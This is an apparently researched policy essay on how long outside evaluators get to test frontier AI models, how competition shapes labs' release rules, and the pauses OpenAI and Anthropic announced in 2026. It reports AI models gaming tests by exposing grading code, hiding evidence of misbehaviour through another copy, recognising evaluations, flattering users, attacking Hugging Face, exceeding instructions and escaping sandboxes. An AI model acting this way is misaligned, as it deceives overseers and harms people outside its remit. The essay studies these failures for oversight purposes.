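The fullest list of outside testing times is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model gathered the entries, mostly from evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents that labs publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Miclchen only spot-checked the entries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of one week for two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

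More recent figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mainly for their ability to do long tasks and AI research. It had 10 business days of access to each of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). In the table below, "UK AISI" is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

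| Model | Released | Who tested it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | About six months (press report) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About two and a half months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI, for catastrophic risks | About one week (press report) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week |
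| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | External evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | One week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
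| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Testing time fell sharply after GPT-4 and GPT-4o and has risen and fallen since. METR had about a week to test most models until early 2025, up to three weeks for GPT-5 that summer, and two weeks for the models of September 2026. The British institute's time fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 less than three months later.

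The early figures are also the least certain. The six months for GPT-4 comes from the Financial Times. OpenAI's system card says that the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the launch, but not how long they had access. The two and a half months for GPT-4o is inferred from the dates of the whole red-teaming programme, and an individual tester may have had much less.

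Many models are missing from the list because nobody published how long their outside tests took. The only Google DeepMind entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024. The missing periods could be shorter than the published ones, since a lab has little reason to advertise a rushed test. But they could also be longer, since evaluators who feel rushed have a reason to publish the dates.

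Evaluators can also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had access to Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. An evaluator may spend the rest of such a week getting its software to run with the new model.

The gap between the tested version and the release is the least documented of the three periods. METR (2026) completed its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. Anthropic had plenty of time to act on a bad result, but METR had tested an early snapshot, and a model can change a good deal in that time. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its launch. METR probably had a version close to the final one, but OpenAI would have had little time to fix anything serious.

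### The 20-day standard

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, also states that testing a substantially new system often requires 20 business days.

METR had 10 business days with each of the September 2026 models, half of the 20-business-day period. The British institute had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of it. Among the recent models, GPT-5 comes closest to 20 business days. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August. But it shared preliminary results on 1 August, and public documents don't show whether its access continued until the launch.

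According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, try known ways of bypassing a model's safeguards and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. With 20 business days or more, they can do all three and repeat a test often enough to tell a real result from chance.

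The length of testing matters most when evaluators find nothing dangerous. A weakness is real however quickly they find it. But if they find no dangerous ability after a week, the model may lack it, or they may not have found the right way to bring it out. A short test therefore tends to err towards making a model look safe.

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one. Anthropic had other evidence, including tests by two governments, but because of the shortage of time it lacked Apollo's outside assessment of deception.

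Twenty days is a rule of thumb. An evaluator that already knows the previous model can check a minor update much faster. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that it was a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, which it had examined for three weeks that summer (METR). A longer test causes more delay, and the lab may keep training the model in the meantime, so after 20 days the results may describe a version that nobody will use.

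The depth of access can matter as much as its length. Charnock and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can only send the model questions and read its answers from those who can retrain it or inspect its internal calculations. They also count as access what the lab tells evaluators about the training data, safeguards and its own test results. Ten days with all of this access could reveal more than 20 days of questions and answers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, describes most outside evaluators' time and access as too limited for rigorous tests.

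### "Just days" at OpenAI

The best direct evidence that competition shortened the tests is an April 2025 report in the Financial Times. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given days to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. They said the tests had become less thorough and blamed pressure to release models quickly. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to launch.

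One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, none of the outside tests since 2024 in the table would have been long enough to find such capabilities at the same pace. Former OpenAI staff also complained that the company sometimes tested a checkpoint and released a later version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched.

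Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they named urgency as the cause, which few people in the public-sector cases did. But most were anonymous, and they described only the tests they knew about. METR had o3 for 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account, so not every tester had "just days".

OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

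Automated testing can fit a large amount of work into a short time. Before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, for automated red teaming (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, 2026). That would take one chip 80 years, but 10,000 chips could finish in under three days. OpenAI also used human red-teamers, outside experts and a limited preview, and called this its "most extensive evaluation period yet". It did not report how many days the period lasted, though that would be a poor measure of how much automated testing was done.

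This only partly supports OpenAI's reply. Automated red teaming is good at trying millions of variations on attacks people have already thought of. It is less clear whether automation can replace a person who, after weeks with a model, notices a kind of failure that nobody has tested for. An update to GPT-4o two weeks after the newspaper's report had a failure of this kind.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

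On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks, which the company described in detail on 2 May. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety tests and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare with the old one. Those users seemed to like it.

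Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new version before launch and judge whether it behaves well, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that a model had to pass before launch checked for it.

The company therefore had to decide whether to act on good numbers or a vague unease. It launched because trial users had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

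That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often like flattery, so a model that flatters them will tend to do better when they compare two versions. Users' approval helped the update pass, and it had also helped to cause the problem during training. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it concluded that this had weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

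OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. People used the faulty version for roughly four days, whereas Robodebt kept running for nearly three years after the public complaints began. A lab can withdraw a model much faster than a government can withdraw a policy, which makes lighter testing easier to justify where the harm is reversible. The harm from bad advice may not be reversible once someone has followed it.

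The company then changed its launch process, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some users volunteer to try new versions earlier. Because it had thought this update too minor to explain, it said it would announce even small updates in future.

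OpenAI does not blame a deadline in its account. The company may have been in a hurry, given what the Financial Times had just reported, but another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. It needed a test for sycophancy, or a rule that gave weight to the testers' doubts. Like Ofqual with its exam algorithm, OpenAI had not decided beforehand what would be bad enough to stop the release. Of the five ways to lower the bar, this case is closest to overriding a result, though the result was only some testers' feeling.

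### Three measurements of one model

More testing time also helps less when a model can cheat on its tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's new family. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of different lengths.

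GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to bypass the task. In one case, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts.

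| How the cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Leaving out the attempts seems fairest, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

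METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's rules on which test results require which safeguards. METR based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended on OpenAI's own figures where an outside measurement would have been most useful.

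Extra days would have helped a little. METR could have closed the loopholes it found and rerun those tasks, although the model might have found new ones. Tasks that are hard enough and difficult to cheat on are scarcer than time. The same month, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

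Evaluators have to do most of that work before the next model arrives, and they may not have long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If the length of task that models can manage doubled every four months, for example, a set of tasks four times as long as today's models can manage would be too easy in eight months. A two-week model test depends on what the evaluator built in the months before, just as the RECOVERY trial could start within days because Britain already had linked health records.

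METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A later model that seems better behaved might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that a traditional test before release could not determine whether it had, because an evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

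### Risks that come before release

External testing usually happens just before a model's public release, but the lab's own staff may have been using the model for months. Labs use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough.

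The first is that some of the most serious risks arise during this internal use. A model that pursues its own aims could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, before an evaluator receives the final checkpoint. Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model, however long, could have prevented it.

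Apollo also argues that the risk depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator who can only send questions to the model can't find out whether the company monitors everywhere its staff use the model, or how managers respond to a warning.

The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave well only when it detects a test. Running the same test for more days gives more evidence of how the model behaves in tests, but it may behave differently after release. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

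Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to be one of the organisations inside the labs, but its point about timing is sound. Final tests come too late for risks that begin before public access, though they remain useful for risks that begin with it, such as a stranger asking for help with a weapon or a chatbot flattering someone who is unwell.

A partial solution is to stop tying outside tests to release dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of release dates. This removes much of the time pressure, because a late finding doesn't delay a product.

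### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR published its first results on 5 November, four days before the release, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment covered the same snapshot of Mythos 5.2 as METR's September test but drew on much more internal information.

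METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Competition therefore limited what outsiders could check, even though this test did not have to be finished within two weeks.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. The terms vary a good deal.

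Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot, the longest of those with a published length, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke the models into doing so, whether the models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.

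METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, will help find faults during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These details come from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

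The fourth evaluator, the nonprofit Transluce, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. That is longer than any outside test in the table since GPT-4o. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The case for inside access is strongest for such models, but Transluce may not publish results about them.

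Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff can reveal problems that an evaluator would not have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

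Under the publication rules, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is one of seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, but it gives a company some control over when bad news appears.

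Whether any of this raises the evaluation bar depends on what happens after a bad result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI's safety work. The published terms do not name a finding that would delay a model.

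## Release rules that respond to rivals, and releases that were delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the April version, states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

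OpenAI set four conditions for using the exception. It would have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, and conclude that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. A group of internal safety leaders advises on safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. As with American agencies' waivers, the people who want the system used also decide whether it qualifies for an exception.

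The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's public model already helps anyone break into a hospital's computers, a second model that does the same gives criminals little they don't have. But this argument fails for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each one is another chance for something to go wrong. If five labs each run a model with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is almost 10 percent, even though each lab could call its own contribution small.

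Critics singled out the exception at once, among them Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). The exception may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses models against the High and Critical levels.

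### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February.

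Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

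Anthropic gives competition as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

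This is unusually direct evidence that competitive pressure can weaken a safety rule, because Anthropic wrote the explanation into the rule itself. It gave up the promise because of what rivals might do later, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

The policy still contains three promises that depend on competitors, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would consider a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

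| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall safety, and to delay until it can |
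| A rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, when the pressure to launch would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover. If it went ahead mainly because rivals' models were already imposing similar risks, it would need explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. It would also have to explain in a public report how its models and safeguards compared with its competitors'. These are real checks on how Anthropic makes the decision, but they set no minimum level of safety.

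### Whether one exception leads to another

The case for release rules that respond to rivals is easy to see if three labs are about equally advanced and the most careful one stops for six months. The other two keep going, and customers move to them. The careful lab's safety researchers fall behind because they no longer work with the most advanced models. The public is hardly safer, because the most dangerous models now come from the other two labs. The argument is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which a lab can make without falling behind.

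Rigid rules can also make testing worse. The employee who led Anthropic's rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. For example, Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment after three months of improvements to a model. According to the policy's changelog, the company found that this pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months.

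The main objection is that each lab's exception can give the next lab a reason to use its own. Suppose one lab launches a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI responds by lowering its own requirements to slightly above that lab's. A third lab that compares itself with OpenAI can then lower its requirements too, and the first lab, facing stronger competition, weakens its safeguards further. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this decline, but how far the other labs could lower their requirements would still depend on the least careful company.

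In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. A company can usually find such an argument when it wants to launch. Anthropic, like Ofqual, would then have no pass mark set in advance.

Labs also copy each other's good practices. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York later put the idea into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. He also accepts that competition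 can drive a race to the bottom, and that a lab at the front speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others both to race towards more powerful AI and to adopt better safeguards. He considers this a bad bargain if even the best safeguards are inadequate. Amodei himself says that a company can set an example from second place, though with less force.

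### What the labs delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least eight delays between August and November 2026, so labs sometimes stop while their rivals keep going.

| Made public | Company and what it delayed | Type | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on its model Astra that did not meet new security rules, and Astra's launch | Internal use and release | Possible Critical hacking ability | Some work still paused on 18 August |
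| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Training | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding | Two weeks, with the largest run held longer |
| About 1 September | Anthropic: unreleased models | Training | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI: its most advanced models | Training | Need for more safeguards, after agents exceeded their instructions | Probably about a month at most |
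| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Failed safety tests | Launch cancelled |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Training | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Release | Safeguards need to keep up | Open-ended |
| 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new model to improve later ones | Internal use | An experiment in slowing development | 14 days per model |

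The August halts began after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then restored them gradually under tighter controls. For two weeks of the halt in reinforcement learning, the company worked partly on strengthening the training environments and attacking them to find weaknesses, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It continued smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. It now monitors far more of its models' activity during training, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

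Meanwhile, OpenAI had concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

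OpenAI's written framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it had worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A threshold set in advance therefore seems to have required the company to stop. OpenAI's account of the pause doesn't mention rivals. OpenAI disclosed the pause two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause. It therefore does not appear to have waited for a competitor to go first, although the two companies may have talked privately.

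As a precaution, OpenAI decided to limit access to Astra's strongest hacking tools, and admitted that this would prevent some agencies and businesses from using them to fix their own security weaknesses (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

Anthropic's summer pause is less well documented. In mid-August the company argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training on unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

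### OpenAI cancels a launch

The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that competition doesn't always lower the evaluation bar. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

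The delay came at a commercially awkward time. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI announced it on the eve of its annual conference for software developers, where it could have shown off a new model. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flattering to users, the company had promised to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and it kept that promise here.

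OpenAI may also have had political reasons for cancelling the launch. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. A company in that position might cancel a launch to protect its reputation, but might not cancel one over a fault that nobody outside the company knew about.

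OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, the next version, 50 days after the cancellation. Whether that was long enough depends on what OpenAI fixed. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. He wanted evidence that the improvement held beyond those tests, and independent oversight of the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the cancellation but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

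OpenAI used the pause in training to look for new faults. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the environments in which it trains and tests AI. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer system. The post also covers the return to frontier training, which suggests that the September pause lasted about a month at most.

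### Six weeks of delay and two or three days of difference

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and better alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

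Nine months earlier, Anthropic had refused to promise that it would stop if its competitors did not. The delay is consistent with the February policy, which leaves the company free to pause whenever it likes. It weakens the argument that competition makes pauses impractical, at least for short ones. But choosing to wait six weeks does not commit the company to a longer delay, such as six months, which would be needed to test the argument.

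Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had made its stock market debut on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One day's share price is weak evidence, and the pressure for speed may return. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes how companies valued at several trillion dollars have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

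The six-week delay also slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. One reason the figure is low is that Anthropic's other research continues, so by January its staff may have found better ways to train the AI model than they had in November.

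Anthropic said it wanted time to improve security and alignment, and a six-week delay for that work could be useful even if the model's abilities arrived almost on schedule. The AI Futures Project is instead measuring how much time the world gains before dangerous AI exists. It also wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

The group estimates that the 14-day wait could slow AI development more than the pretraining delay, because the wait recurs with every new model and the pretraining delay happens only once. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the wait applies before the company uses a new model to improve future ones. If the rule stayed in force throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the group estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about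 two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

The wait also gives evaluators two weeks with a model before the model can affect its successors, which addresses part of Apollo's complaint that tests at release come too late. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company could shorten or drop it if rivals pulled ahead.

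Anthropic's hold on general release may have delayed very little so far. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the hold covers new advanced models, and that Anthropic had released its latest ones only three weeks before. The hold will start to cost the company money once it has a better model ready and a competitor is selling one.

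Like the known public-sector failures, these eight delays are not a random sample, because AI companies have good reasons to announce that they slowed down. The delays show that labs can stop under competitive pressure, especially after a serious incident, but not how often they lower their evaluation bar instead.

### How voluntary is the American framework?

Governments can also delay releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which would roughly match the EU's 20-day standard. But 30 days is the maximum, so a lab that offered access for three days could still be within the framework.

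The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has other ways to keep a model off the market. On 12 June, in the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

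OpenAI also postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 for weeks after the government raised cybersecurity concerns, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, and limited the first release at the government's request. OpenAI called its testing of the model its most extensive yet, but some of the time for that testing may have come from the unplanned delay.

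A lab can still legally refuse early access, but calling the order voluntary understates the pressure to agree. After June, a lab would have to consider that officials might restrict the model anyway, and that a forced withdrawal would do it more harm than waiting a few weeks.

Government pressure could partly solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. If every leading American lab has to wait, none would fall behind the others, though all could fall behind foreign rivals. In June, however, the export controls applied only to Anthropic, which is closer to the situation it had feared.

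The same government adds to the urgency. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" President Trump wrote in September, repeating that he would not slow AI down. A lab can't easily tell from this whether officials will care more about a late launch or a dangerous one, and officials may treat companies differently.

Amodei wants Congress to give the government legal power to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants a defined procedure for using that power, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can prevent disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risks is so immature. He still prefers government power to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

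A published procedure would at least show what evidence officials require. In November 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration would not disclose details of its existing procedure (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without those details, the public can't tell how long officials spend on a model, which tests they run, or what result would lead them to object.

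## Does the public-sector record apply to frontier labs?

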